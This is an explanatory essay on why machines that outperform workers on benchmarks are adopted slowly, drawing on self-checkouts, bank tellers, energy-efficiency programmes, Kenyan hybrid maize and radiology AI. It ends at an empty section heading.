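# What slow adoption of supposedly superior automation reveals about unmeasured quality

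## What does it mean for a machine to be better than a worker?

Most forecasts of automation assume that once a machine does a job as well as a person, or nearly as well for much less money, employers buy the machine and hire fewer people. Employers often do, but in several well-documented cases a machine beat skilled workers on tests, or cost a fraction of their wages, and the workers kept their jobs for years. Radiology is the best-known case. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton declared that "people should stop training radiologists now", but in 2025, as Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training posts. The tests may have missed something that hospitals and patients care about, or the machines may really have been better and something else slowed their adoption.

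### Scoring a supermarket till

Suppose a supermarket chain wants to know whether a self-checkout is better than a cashier. It prepares two hundred ordinary baskets, puts each one through both kinds of till, then records the pricing errors and the staff time. This test is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare machines with each other or with people. A medical benchmark works the same way, with X-rays in place of baskets.

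The chain can now calculate the machine's *measured advantage*, which is how far it outperforms the worker on the qualities the test scored, plus any saving in cost. Suppose the self-checkout and the cashier charge wrong prices equally often. A cashier who earns €15 an hour and serves thirty customers an hour costs the shop 50 cents a basket. An attendant on the same wage who watches six self-checkouts, each handling twenty customers an hour, costs 12.5 cents a basket. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, the self-checkout's measured advantage is 37.5 cents a basket.

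Cashiers also see what goes into the bag, which the test did not measure. In 2026 the University of Leicester published findings from 39 retailers, with a combined turnover of €1 trillion, whose store losses rose by 22% on average in the first year after self-checkouts arrived. Some of the losses came from theft and some from honest mistakes with barcodes, but the retailers could not tell how much came from each (their estimates of the share due to theft ranged from 6% to 80%). Shoppers failed to scan an item in 1% to 4.8% of transactions, at an average cost of €2.50, or between 2.5 and 12 cents a basket. Customers who left without paying at all were much rarer but cost €88 each, so one in every 235 baskets would wipe out the chain's saving. The chain's own testers knew how to work the machine and had no wish to steal, so their test would not have shown these losses.

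Loss prevention is in this case an *unmeasured quality*, meaning anything about the work that its users value and the test did not score. Shoppers' goodwill may be another. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes a survey in which people who had used a staffed till on their last trip reported more loyalty to the store than people who had used a self-checkout. This is weak evidence on its own, because shoppers choose their own queue and the loyal ones may prefer cashiers. The hotel doorman is a clearer example. An automatic door opens as reliably as he does, but the advertising executive Rory Sutherland (2018) argues in *Reducing activities to their core misses the point* that the doorman also recognises guests, provides security and signals the hotel's status.

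A quality is unmeasured only relative to a particular test. The chain could add losses to its scoring rule, and retailers that did start watching them found remedies. On-screen prompts led customers to correct themselves in more than 80% of cases, according to the Leicester study, and one retailer cut walkouts by 28% with exit gates. "Better than a worker" can mean ahead on the things somebody chose to score, or ahead on everything the buyer cares about. The second is far harder to establish, and much of the argument about automation comes from people switching between the two meanings.

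*Adoption* is the use of the machine in ordinary work, whether or not anyone loses a job. *Displacement* is a fall in the work that people do, or that employers pay for, because a machine does it. Self-checkout has been widely adopted, accounting for 54% of store transactions in the Leicester study, but it has caused less displacement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers*, a page in the US government's handbook of occupations, puts the number of American cashiers at 3,157,200 in 2024 and projects a 10% fall by 2034, which the Bureau attributes to both online shopping and self-service tills. The two sources cover different sets of shops, so their percentages can't be compared directly, but heavy use of self-checkout clearly coexists with a large remaining workforce.

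Finally, the *adoption gap* is the use predicted from test results and prices minus the use observed. If the chain's benchmark implied that 80% of baskets should go through the machines and only 54% do, the gap is 26 percentage points. Because the 80% is a forecast, a gap can open if buyers are slow or if the forecaster read too much into the test.

### Three ways for a job to survive

People who remark that a machine "hasn't replaced anybody" may have any of three situations in mind.

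A machine that beats cashiers on a benchmark may still go unused. If a store chain sees the result, declines to buy the machine and keeps its cashiers, the adoption gap is as wide as it can be. That gap needs explaining, because a sensible buyer who passes up a measured advantage must be weighing something else against it.

In other cases, a business installs the machine and keeps its staff. Cashiers oversee the self-checkouts, check the ages of people buying alcohol, process returns and fetch orders for collection. There is hardly any adoption gap to explain here, and reluctance to use the machine is not what protects these jobs.

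A machine may also take over part of the work while the rest grows. Cheaper checkouts might let the chain open more shops with fewer cashiers in each, so the total number of cashiers could hold steady even though machines had displaced people from scanning.

A steady headcount is consistent with each of these explanations. To tell them apart, we need records of how much people use the machine and how workers spend their hours, which are scarcer than employment totals. Estimates of how much of an occupation AI could perform can't replace these records because, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) points out, they do not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology, whether the firm will use it for a given task, or whether a worker will lose a job.

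### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually begin with tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out a framework in which firms assign each task to workers or capital, and more tasks move from workers to capital as AI improves or equipment gets cheaper. A job is a bundle of these tasks. Cashiers greet customers, scan, take payment, bag, handle returns, answer questions, sign people up for store cards and count the money at the end of a shift. A self-checkout handles scanning and payment, leaves the bagging to the customer, and does none of the other tasks.

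Whether the remaining tasks still make up a job depends on why the tasks were grouped together. Splitting work lets people specialise, but somebody then has to coordinate the pieces, and economists think a job's boundaries fall where these two pressures balance. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, in which AI can either help a human with one task or do it alone while the human does the other. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes one and the human job narrows, and employment can then fall if demand for the product does not respond much to price. If the tasks can't be reassigned separately (a strong bundle), AI improves the work and the human stays in the job. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk, lists what can tie tasks together: a need to synchronise actions, knowledge from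 one task that helps with another, and outcomes that nobody can measure separately.

This theory is intuitive, but there is little direct measurement of it so far. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes limited direct evidence on how AI reshapes bundles within real projects. Bundles also don't protect everyone. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, the economist Joshua Gans shows that a bundle can preserve the most expert job while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) adds that a partly automated job can disappear entirely when the remaining tasks are too few or too intermittent to keep one person busy.

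The leftover tasks may also gain in value. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, explains this with Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If a failure at any step ruins the result, the overall chance of success is the chances at each step multiplied together. In a ten-step process where nine steps are 90% reliable, raising the tenth from 80% to 90% lifts the overall chance of success by about 4 percentage points. If machines bring the nine up to 99%, the same improvement in the tenth, human step is worth about 9 points. The effect should be much weaker at a till than in surgery or rocketry, because one unscanned yoghurt does not ruin a basket of groceries.

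The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan raised a more basic doubt about treating jobs as bundles of tasks, in a 2025 remark that Willison reproduced on a software blog. Narayanan suspects most people would say they couldn't break their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating each one would automate the job. The model seems plausible for other people's jobs because outsiders miss the nuances. If he is right, a list of duties, like a test, leaves some qualities of the work unmeasured.

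### When cheaper work means more of it

The number of people in an occupation is the amount produced multiplied by the labour in each unit. If a machine removes half the labour per unit, output has to double to keep everyone employed. In the nineteenth century, according to Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, power looms automated 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, so output had to rise fifty-fold for employment merely to stand still. Factory weaving jobs in fact increased, because cloth became cheap and people turned out to want a great deal of it. (That count covers factories and leaves out the handloom weavers who worked at home.)

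Farming, by contrast, employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and only 2% in 2000, Autor notes. Harvests grew enormously, but households spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and demand grew more slowly than farm productivity. Automation has to lower prices before demand can respond, and sometimes it barely does. Economists use the term "so-so automation" for machines only marginally better than the people they replace. Firms install them to trim costs, but productivity rises only modestly, and workers lose out without much benefit to anyone else. Whether a job survives automation is therefore poor evidence of how good the machine is.

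### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are the standard example of a job that survived automation. Cash machines arrived in American banks in the 1970s and took over two of tellers' most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. By Autor's figures, the number of machines rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Teller employment rose slightly, from 500,000 in 1980 to roughly 550,000 in 2010, but fell as a share of all jobs.

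Bessen's explanation has two parts. First, cash machines made branches cheaper to run by reducing the number of tellers at the average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Banks competing for customers then opened more branches, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. Together, these changes left the number of urban tellers at about 93% of its starting level, so new branches made up for most of the loss. Second, tellers handled less cash and spent more time getting to know customers, especially small businesses, and selling them loans and cards.

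The effect of cash machines on teller employment is less clear than the popular story suggests. Autor points out that deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Some of those branches would presumably have opened without the machines, with more tellers in each. Teller employment held steady for decades as cash machines became widespread, but this does not show that the machines created teller jobs, and Autor warns against treating the case as typical.

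Teller employment then fell. Autor's series ends in 2010, near the peak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, a survey of employers, counted 607,960 tellers, and the same survey counted 423,570 in May 2020. The Bureau's occupational handbook, which counts a little differently, listed 560,000 for 2010 and projected a slight rise to 567,300 by 2020. The current edition, *Tellers*, lists 339,200 for 2025, 39% fewer than in 2010, and projects 294,500 by 2035.

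Phones caused much of the decline in teller jobs. Once customers could deposit a cheque by photographing it, many had no reason to visit a branch. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, describes a spike in closures as mobile and online banking spread, especially at large banks. Cash machines had automated tasks inside the branch, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Phones instead reduced the need for branches, and so for the bundle of tasks that had protected tellers' jobs for thirty years. Someone who concluded in 2010 that tellers were safe from automation would have understood the history correctly but been badly wrong about what came next.

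### Four explanations for slow adoption

Bundles and rising demand explain why workers can stay on after a machine comes into use, but not why buyers don't adopt a machine with a large measured advantage, or use it far less than its scores and price would predict. Four explanations are possible, and more than one can be true at once. Buyers may have noticed a quality that the benchmark didn't measure. Liability and licensing rules may require a qualified human to do the work or take responsibility for it, however well the machine performs. Professionals or customers may distrust a machine that would in fact serve them better. And firms may need years to reorganise their work, retrain staff and replace old equipment before even an excellent machine pays for itself.

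## What can be inferred when buyers pass over a better machine?

When a buyer turns down a machine with a large measured advantage, the obvious conclusion is that the buyer knows something the test missed. This inference relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that choices show what people value. If a shop could have a cheaper automated till but keeps its cashier, the cashier must be worth the extra money to the shop, whatever the benchmark results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made a similar argument about AI, treating firms' modest use of the models as a sign of what the models could not yet do.

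People's choices at different prices can put fairly narrow bounds on what something is worth to them. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018) estimates the value of extra warmth to low-income families in Michigan whose homes a government programme had insulated for free. Insulation cut the cost of keeping a house one degree Fahrenheit warmer for a winter month from $2.17 to $1.67. Thermometer readings suggested that insulated homes were 0.65 degrees warmer than similar ones, though the estimate was too rough to rule out no difference. On that estimate, the insulated families bought 0.65 degrees of warmth for $1.09 a month, so it was worth at least that much to them. Families without insulation could have bought the same warmth for $1.41 and did not, so it was worth no more than that to them.

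### Choices that reveal little

The Michigan calculation works because a family can turn the thermostat up whenever it likes, pays the bill, and feels the warmth. Many buyers of machines do not meet all three conditions.

Some are misinformed. Allcott and Greenstone (2012), in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?*, describe a national survey in which more than half of Americans misjudged, by over 40%, the difference in fuel costs between their own car and the one they had nearly bought. We can't work out how much these people care about fuel from the cars they chose. (Their mistakes ran in both directions, so the survey doesn't show that people buy too many thirsty cars either.)

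Some people can't buy at all. A patient who would happily take a prescription from a machine can't show that preference if the law allows only doctors to prescribe, and a farmer can't plant seed that no local shop stocks.

The person who chooses often isn't the one who benefits. Landlords usually choose a home's insulation, while tenants usually pay to heat it. In California, owner-occupied houses are 12 to 20% more likely to have insulation than comparable rented ones. Allcott and Greenstone estimate that this conflict raises American households' energy use by only about 1%. In *Comments on the July 2012 Revision*, written for the American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), a research and advocacy group, Nadel and Langer (2012) reply that California is a poor place to study the problem because its building codes require insulation in both rented and owned homes.

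Purchases can mislead as much as refusals do, since a tool can spread widely without improving results, as computer-aided mammography did.

### The adoption condition

It helps to write down everything that bears on the decision. A buyer adopts a machine if

measured quality advantage + price saving + difference in unmeasured quality > switching cost + checking cost + added expected liability + distaste or misjudgement

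or, in letters, Q + P + U > S + C + L + D, with every term in dollars per case. Q and P together are the measured advantage. U is negative when the worker is better on the qualities nobody scored. *Switching cost* is what the user must spend or reorganise to put the machine to work, spread over the cases it will handle, and *checking cost* is the human time needed to find and correct the machine's errors. Expected liability is the chance of a lawsuit or penalty multiplied by what it would cost, and only the increase over the worker's own figure counts. The last term covers buyers who dislike the machine and buyers who get their sums wrong. These are different things, because a buyer who dislikes the machine does lose something by using it, while a mistake disappears once somebody corrects it.

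Suppose an insurer pays its clerks $20 to settle a claim, and a machine can do it for $4. On a test set of old claims, the clerks make a serious error in 3% of cases and the machine in 2%, and each error costs the firm $200. The machine therefore saves $16 in price and an average of $2 in errors, a measured advantage of $18 a claim. The insurer considers the offer but keeps its clerks.

If the insurer acted on the condition above, we can infer from its refusal only that its hidden costs (the loss of unmeasured quality plus everything on the right-hand side) are at least $18 a claim. The four insurers below each have hidden costs of $20 a claim, so all of them would refuse.

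| Dollars per claim | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C | Insurer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured quality lost | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switching cost | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Checking cost | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Added expected liability | 1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Distaste or misjudgement | 0 | 1 | 13 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Insurer A keeps customers because a clerk treats them kindly after a burglary, and B fears the courts. D would have to spend $300,000 rebuilding its computer systems, or $15 for each of the 20,000 claims it expects to handle. All three are right to refuse. If C's $13 is pure misjudgement, its real hidden costs are only $7 and it is losing $11 a claim by refusing. The four would also respond to different events. A change in the law would persuade B but not A, and D would buy if it had ten times as many claims, because its switching cost would fall to $1.50 a claim.

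A price cut can narrow down the total hidden cost. If the vendor drops its price to $1, the measured advantage rises to $21 and all four insurers buy. We then learn that their hidden costs lie between $18 and $21, but we still don't know which insurer is which.

The lower bound also depends on the $18 being right. Suppose the machine makes serious errors in 2% of the old claims but 10% of fresh ones. On fresh claims, its errors then cost $14 a claim more than the clerks' errors do, and its advantage falls to $2. An outsider who trusted the test would look for $18 of hidden costs when $2 would explain the refusal.

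### The energy-efficiency gap

Economists have argued about this inference for decades, over insulation, furnaces and light bulbs. In 1979 the writer Daniel Yergin and a group at Harvard Business School suggested that the United States could use 30 to 40% less energy without lowering its standard of living. A 1993 review concluded that Americans could save between 20 and 60% of their electricity at a profit. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey calculated that $520 billion of investment would bring gross savings of more than $1.2 trillion and cut energy use in 2020 by about 23%. Engineers reach such figures by taking the cost of a better furnace, estimating the energy it will save each year, and assuming a lifetime and an interest rate. The result serves as a benchmark score, and by that score households were passing up large net savings. Economists call the difference between the profitable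 and actual levels of energy saving the *energy-efficiency gap*.

Allcott and Greenstone's model of the decision is a simpler relative of the adoption condition. A household buys the efficient appliance if

γ × (discounted energy savings) − ξ > c

where c is the extra purchase price, ξ is any cost the analyst can't see (a negative ξ is a hidden benefit), and γ is the weight the household puts on the savings. A household that reckons correctly has a γ of 1. If γ is below 1, something is making the household undervalue the savings, such as poor information or inattention, and Allcott and Greenstone reserve the word "gap" for this case. Suppose an efficient air conditioner costs $100 more and saves $150 over its life. A household that refuses it may face hidden costs of at least $50, or may be counting less than two-thirds of the savings, or some of each.

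Many analysts have settled the question by assumption. Those who assume that buyers are well informed conclude that the hidden costs are large, while those who assume there are no hidden costs conclude that buyers are careless. An early study of 65 air-conditioner purchases and a later one of heating systems found that households behaved as if they demanded a return of 15 to 25% a year on money spent saving energy. Nadel and Langer, quoting the energy analyst Howard Geller, rightly object that such a rate only restates the puzzle without explaining it.

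Some direct evidence of hidden costs comes from the free energy audits that the US Department of Energy gives small and medium-sized firms. The firms passed over nearly half of the recommended investments that would have paid for themselves quickly. Their reasons included a lack of staff to do the work, the risk of inconveniencing employees and suspected problems with the equipment, all ordinary business costs that engineers' estimates leave out.

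Misjudgement can be tested too, and *Evaluating Energy Efficiency Policies* (Allcott 2017) describes several ways researchers have done it. When petrol prices rise, a used car that burns more fuel should lose a calculable amount of value relative to an economical one. Allcott and Nathan Wozny found that prices in 86 million used-car sales moved slightly less than they should have, so buyers slightly undervalued fuel costs. Other researchers gave people accurate figures to see whether they chose differently. In two experiments with new-car buyers, the information did not change the fuel economy of the cars they bought, and experiments with light bulbs found moderate inattention at most. On this evidence, γ is slightly below 1, which could not account for savings on McKinsey's scale. Nadel and Langer cite a review of 28 studies of car buyers whose results were much more mixed. About half implied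 that people seriously undervalue fuel savings, and the rest that they value them fully or too highly.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the investments paid off. By 2012 dozens of evaluations had covered the federal Weatherization Assistance Program, which insulates poor families' homes. The average job cost $2,600 and saved $260 a year on gas. Allcott and Greenstone noted that savings lasting ten years would not repay the cost at any positive interest rate, while savings lasting fifteen or twenty years would return 5.6% or 7.8% a year. Nadel and Langer replied that the source of those figures assumed twenty years and an interest rate of 2.9%, which makes the savings worth about $3,900, well above the cost of the job. They added that the calculation left out the comfort of a less draughty house. Both sides used the same data, and whether there was any gap to explain depended on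 how long insulation lasts and what interest rate to apply.

### Offering the upgrade for nothing

Fowlie and colleagues tested the engineering figures in the field, using roughly 30,000 Michigan households that seemed to qualify for the same federal programme, which pays the whole bill. An auditor visits the home and uses software to estimate what each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose projected savings at least cover their cost. The average home in the study received about $5,000 of work, typically attic insulation and draught sealing, and in a third of cases a new furnace.

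*Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) reports an experiment on a federal home-insulation programme. The researchers could not bar anyone from the programme, so they encouraged a randomly chosen quarter of the households to apply. A canvassing firm made nearly 7,000 home visits and more than 9,000 personal phone calls, helped people fill in the forms and sometimes drove them to the agency's office. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each home that was insulated. Among the encouraged households, 15% applied and almost 6% had the work done, compared with 2% and less than 1% of the other households.

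Here the work was free and the projected savings were large, yet about 94% of the encouraged households went without it. Fowlie and colleagues suggest that one reason may be the remaining hassle of deciding, dealing with staff and contractors, and having builders in the house. Some families may also have doubted that an application would succeed or that the work would help much. The experiment can't separate these reasons, but it does show that paperwork and lack of information were only part of the explanation, because the campaign addressed both and raised take-up by only five percentage points.

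To measure the savings, the researchers compared the energy bills of everyone in the encouraged group with the bills of everyone else. Since chance alone decided who was in which group, any difference must come from the extra 5% of homes that the campaign got insulated. A 1% drop across the whole encouraged group, for example, would mean a 20% drop in those homes. The estimate was about 20%, only 30% of the savings the software had projected. At an interest rate of 3%, the software projected savings worth $9,810 a home over the life of the improvements, but the actual savings were worth only $2,920. At 6%, they were worth about $2,349. The work cost $4,585. A family paying for it themselves would have lost 2.3% a year on an investment that was supposed to return 12%.

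The researchers checked thermostats and thermometers and found no significant sign that families had used part of the saving to keep their rooms warmer. They suspect the software that projected the savings, because it overestimated how much gas the homes burned before the work by more than 25% and so counted savings on gas that nobody used. They also note that contracts in this business carry no penalty when projected savings fail to appear, so the company making the projection had little reason to check it.

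Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021) reach a different breakdown for Illinois in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*. They attribute up to 41% of the shortfall to errors in the engineering model, mostly about wall insulation, 43% to variation in workmanship and only 6% to warmer rooms. The Michigan researchers found no link between savings and a contractor's experience, but experience is a crude measure of workmanship.

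Fowlie and colleagues concluded that there may be little energy-efficiency gap to explain, because people rarely buy investments that lose money. That fits households who would have to pay, but it can't fully explain why the Michigan families, who would have paid nothing, turned down savings of about $230 a year. Their refusal still points to hidden costs, though much smaller ones than an analyst who believed the software's estimates would have inferred.

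Efficiency advocates criticised the study as soon as a first version appeared in 2015. ACEEE's *Residential energy efficiency works* (2015) raised three main objections. First, the programme also aims to improve health, safety and comfort, and an official evaluation had valued such benefits at $3,466 a home, compared with $3,917 for energy savings. Second, the study took place while agencies were rushing to spend money from the 2009 stimulus package. Third, it covered one programme in part of one state. *Two weeks on, a "WAP-up" on that E2e weatherization study*, from the environmental group NRDC, added that the costs included safety repairs that nobody expects to pay for themselves, such as replacing a furnace that might leak carbon monoxide.

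The objection about repairs matters little. Safety and other extra work made up about a fifth of the average bill, and taking a fifth off $4,585 leaves roughly $3,670, still more than the researchers' highest estimate of the savings ($3,459). The objection about health and comfort is more serious, because the programme pays for itself if those benefits are worth $3,466. Fowlie and colleagues doubt that such benefits are large. They examined a different official estimate, which valued the deaths avoided by a typical job at nearly $5,000, and traced it to a survey question asking whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or cold. Analysts had used a series of assumptions to convert the answers into death rates. But if ACEEE is right about the benefits, the refusals are harder to understand, because the families were turning down something even more valuable.

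As for the narrow sample, a separate study by Allcott and Greenstone of Wisconsin programmes open to better-off households found gas savings only 29% as large as the engineers' figure. In another ACEEE paper, *Critiques of Energy Efficiency Policies and Programs*, Nadel (2016) accepts that the Michigan savings fell far short and that warmer rooms do not explain it. He suggests adjusting the audits to each home's actual bills, which can raise their accuracy to about 90%. Nadel also complained, in an energy economists' newsletter, that the researchers had data on only 436 insulated homes in the experimental group. The estimate is imprecise, and the true saving could plausibly be as high as 36%, but even that would be little more than half of what the software projected. A non-experimental comparison covering about 2,000 insulated homes put the saving lower, at 8 to 10%.

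Most of this gap was an error in the benchmark. *Assessing the Energy-Efficiency Gap* (Gerarden, Newell and Stavins, 2017) puts such errors in a separate category from market failures and the quirks of buyers' psychology. The wrong term in the adoption condition was the measured advantage, which everybody had treated as known.

### Hybrid maize in Kenya

A benchmark that is right on average can still be wrong for the people who refuse the technology. Trials at Kenyan research stations found that hybrid maize (seed bred by crossing different lines) and fertiliser raised harvests by 40 to 100%. Nearly all American farmers plant hybrids, but many Kenyan farmers did not, and the share using them did not grow between 1996 and 2004.

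Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, found that about 90% of the households in a large survey had already planted hybrid maize at some point, on average 19 years earlier. This is evidence against the usual explanation for slow adoption, that farmers had yet to learn what the seed could do. At least 30% of households switched into or out of hybrid maize from one survey round to the next, which let Suri compare the same farmers with and without it and estimate how much each would gain.

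The average gain from hybrid seed was 60%, not counting the trouble of getting hold of it. Some farmers stood to gain as much as 150%, while many would have gained nothing or lost money. Farmers with good returns planted hybrid every season, and those whose gain was close to zero started and stopped as seed became easier or harder to get. Surprisingly, a small group who would have gained the most never used it. They lived far from anyone selling seed or fertiliser, and they would have had to make the journey every year because replanting seed from last year's hybrid crop gives little benefit. When that journey is taken into account, most of these refusals look sensible.

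The 150% estimate is for farmers who did not grow hybrid in any survey year, so it depends on Suri's assumptions about how farmers choose. Bird (2020), in *Filling a niche*, notes that a large majority of Kenyan farmers had adopted hybrids by the early 1990s, and argues that shortages of varieties suited to local conditions help explain low adoption across the region. Some farmers also made poor decisions. In experiments that Suri reviews, offering Kenyan farmers fertiliser at harvest time, when they might otherwise have put off buying it, raised its use by 17%, about as much as halving its price.

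Suri's farmers are a real-life case of the four-insurer example. Those with the most to gain needed a seed shop nearby, while others had nothing to gain from the seed on offer and needed a different one. An outsider who saw a 60% average gain and a minority of farmers refusing it would have assumed they lacked information and sent out more leaflets.

### Telling the explanations apart

In each of these cases, somebody learned why buyers refused by seeing who responded to a change, whether they made the change themselves or only observed it. The same method can test the four explanations for slow adoption of a better machine (unmeasured quality, liability, distrust and the time needed to reorganise), because each predicts a different response.

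If buyers refuse a machine because of unmeasured quality, measuring it where the work is done should explain their refusal. Once the score includes rework, complaints and losses, the measured advantage should shrink until the low use looks reasonable, as much of it did in Michigan. If the advantage is as large in the field as on the benchmark and buyers still refuse, they have some other reason. But a field study also covers only what somebody thought to record, and the dispute over insulation and health shows how much the omissions can matter.

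If liability is what holds buyers back, use should jump when somebody else takes on the risk. Insurer B would buy the same machine at once if its maker or the state agreed to pay for its errors, but insurers A and D would not. A maker's guarantee is ambiguous evidence, though, because buyers also learn from it that the maker trusts its own product. A change in the law that the maker did not choose gives clearer evidence.

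Distrust should fade with experience, so people who have used the machine for a while, perhaps because an employer made them, should want it more than people who have never tried it. If they drop it after a fair trial, distrust is a poor explanation, and they have probably found a fault the test didn't cover. Kenyan farmers had decades to overcome any suspicion of hybrid seed, and many still didn't plant it.

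If the obstacle is the time it takes to reorganise, new organisations should adopt first. A newly founded insurer has no old computer system to rebuild and no clerks to retrain, so it avoids most of insurer D's $15 while facing the same law and customers. If new firms hire clerks too, switching cost is not holding the old ones back. The comparison has to be between firms doing similar work, because a start-up may pick the easy claims, or may worry less about lawsuits because it has little to lose. Reorganisation is also the only one of the four explanations under which the gap should close on a timetable, as old equipment wears out, even if the machine, people's opinion of it and the law stay the same.

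## Why are radiologists still in demand after a decade of machines beating them on tests?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, ultrasound images, and CT and MRI scans. In 2016 their work looked unusually easy to automate because the images were already digital and researchers could score a computer's answers against a doctor's. Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better than people at these tasks within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, recalls that he also compared them to a coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down.

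The following year, he seemed to be right. CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. Mousa notes that it was free and could classify a scan in under a second on a single consumer graphics card. Several companies have since released models that cover hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on benchmarks for accuracy and speed. On paper, the software offered hospitals a large advantage over doctors who earn half a million dollars a year.

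Hospitals have kept hiring radiologists, and the number active in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than sixty days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The trainee intake that year was a record 1,208 posts, 4% more than in 2024. Knowable Magazine cites a projection that the profession will grow by 26% or more over the next three decades.

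Some reports of a shortage count radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than radiologists, who interpret the images. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) starts from Hinton's prediction but gives figures for technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, which has about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, and software that reads images doesn't do technologists' work, so the technologist shortage isn't evidence for or against his forecast.

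In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would in future work with AI and get more done. That clarification makes part of his forecast defensible, but the advice to stop training radiologists also depended on the assumptions that a machine that reads images well on a test also reads them well in a hospital, and that reading images is most of a radiologist's job.

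### What the tests left out

Most of the products available to hospitals during the decade check for one kind of finding on one kind of image. One model looks for nodules on a chest CT and another looks for broken ribs. A radiologist looks for both at once, along with anything else that might be there. Hospitals can run dozens of models through a single platform, but they still get back a list of separate results. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American scans.

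Narrow coverage also removes most of the saving in price. If CheXNet rules out pneumonia, somebody still has to check the same X-ray for a cracked rib or a tumour, and that person's time costs what it did before. P in the adoption condition is therefore close to zero, however cheap the software is.

The test cases were also easier than real ones. Developers usually keep an image only if two or three experts agreed on the diagnosis or a laboratory result confirmed it, and they throw out images that are blurry, too dark or oddly angled. This skews the collections towards the cases that doctors already diagnose best. In a 2022 study that Mousa describes, an algorithm for spotting pneumonia did worse when the disease was mild, or when the patient had something that resembles it, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. Children, women and ethnic minorities are also under-represented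 in many of these collections, and models tend to do worse on these groups.

Accuracy often falls when a model moves to a new hospital. One pneumonia model, trained on chest X-rays from a single hospital, did substantially worse at another. Some of this loss was avoidable, because the model was fitted too closely to its training images, but some came from differences in scanners and in how hospitals record their data. Mousa puts the worst losses at 20 percentage points. Developers often don't look for such losses. Among the models from 2024 whose makers said how many sites they had tested, 38% had data from only one hospital. A careful buyer therefore has to test the software on its own patients first, which adds to the switching cost.

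Radiologists also know things about the patient that the image doesn't show. One told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks on the scan. Giving the model the patient's history could help, but a wrong history can mislead it. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 246 brain MRI scans showing a tumour or a stroke, giving them either the correct diagnosis or a false one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 interpreted 99.6% of the scans correctly when given the correct diagnosis, but only 44.5% when given the false one. Neuro-VL, the researchers' own model, whose training included examples of mistaken premises, fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. Referring doctors often have a hunch about what is wrong, and a second opinion is of little use if it simply agrees with them.

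Some models may answer questions about X-rays without using the image. In the 2026 paper *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, three human readers scored between 59% and 81% on a set of chest X-ray questions, and the model Gemma-4-26B scored 69%. The model's score is within the human range, but if it can answer some questions without the X-ray, the score partly measures something other than the ability to read X-rays.

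### How much of the job is reading?

A study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and occasionally with patients, teaching, and checking whether colleagues had ordered the right examination. If a perfect machine took over all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each scan would take 64% of the time it takes now. A radiologist could then handle about 1.6 times as many scans, which is a big gain but far from replacement.

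A reader who commented on Mousa's article objected that the study covered only hospital staff, while many radiologists now read scans entirely from home, with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. The reader gave no data, but the point is a good one. Jeff Chang, a co-founder of Rad AI, gives a much higher figure for desk work. He says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that reporting used to take 75 to 80% of a radiologist's day. Chang's company sells software for drafting reports, so he has an interest in a high figure, and "reporting" may include more than the 2012 researchers counted as interpretation. But if the share is 80%, a machine that did all of that work perfectly would let each radiologist handle five times as many scans.

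Remote radiologists have what Garicano and colleagues call a weak bundle, a job in which little ties reading scans to other tasks. If other tasks have protected radiologists, pay and vacancies should fall for remote readers well before they fall for those in hospitals. National averages combine the two groups, so they can't show whether this is happening.

### How the newest models compare

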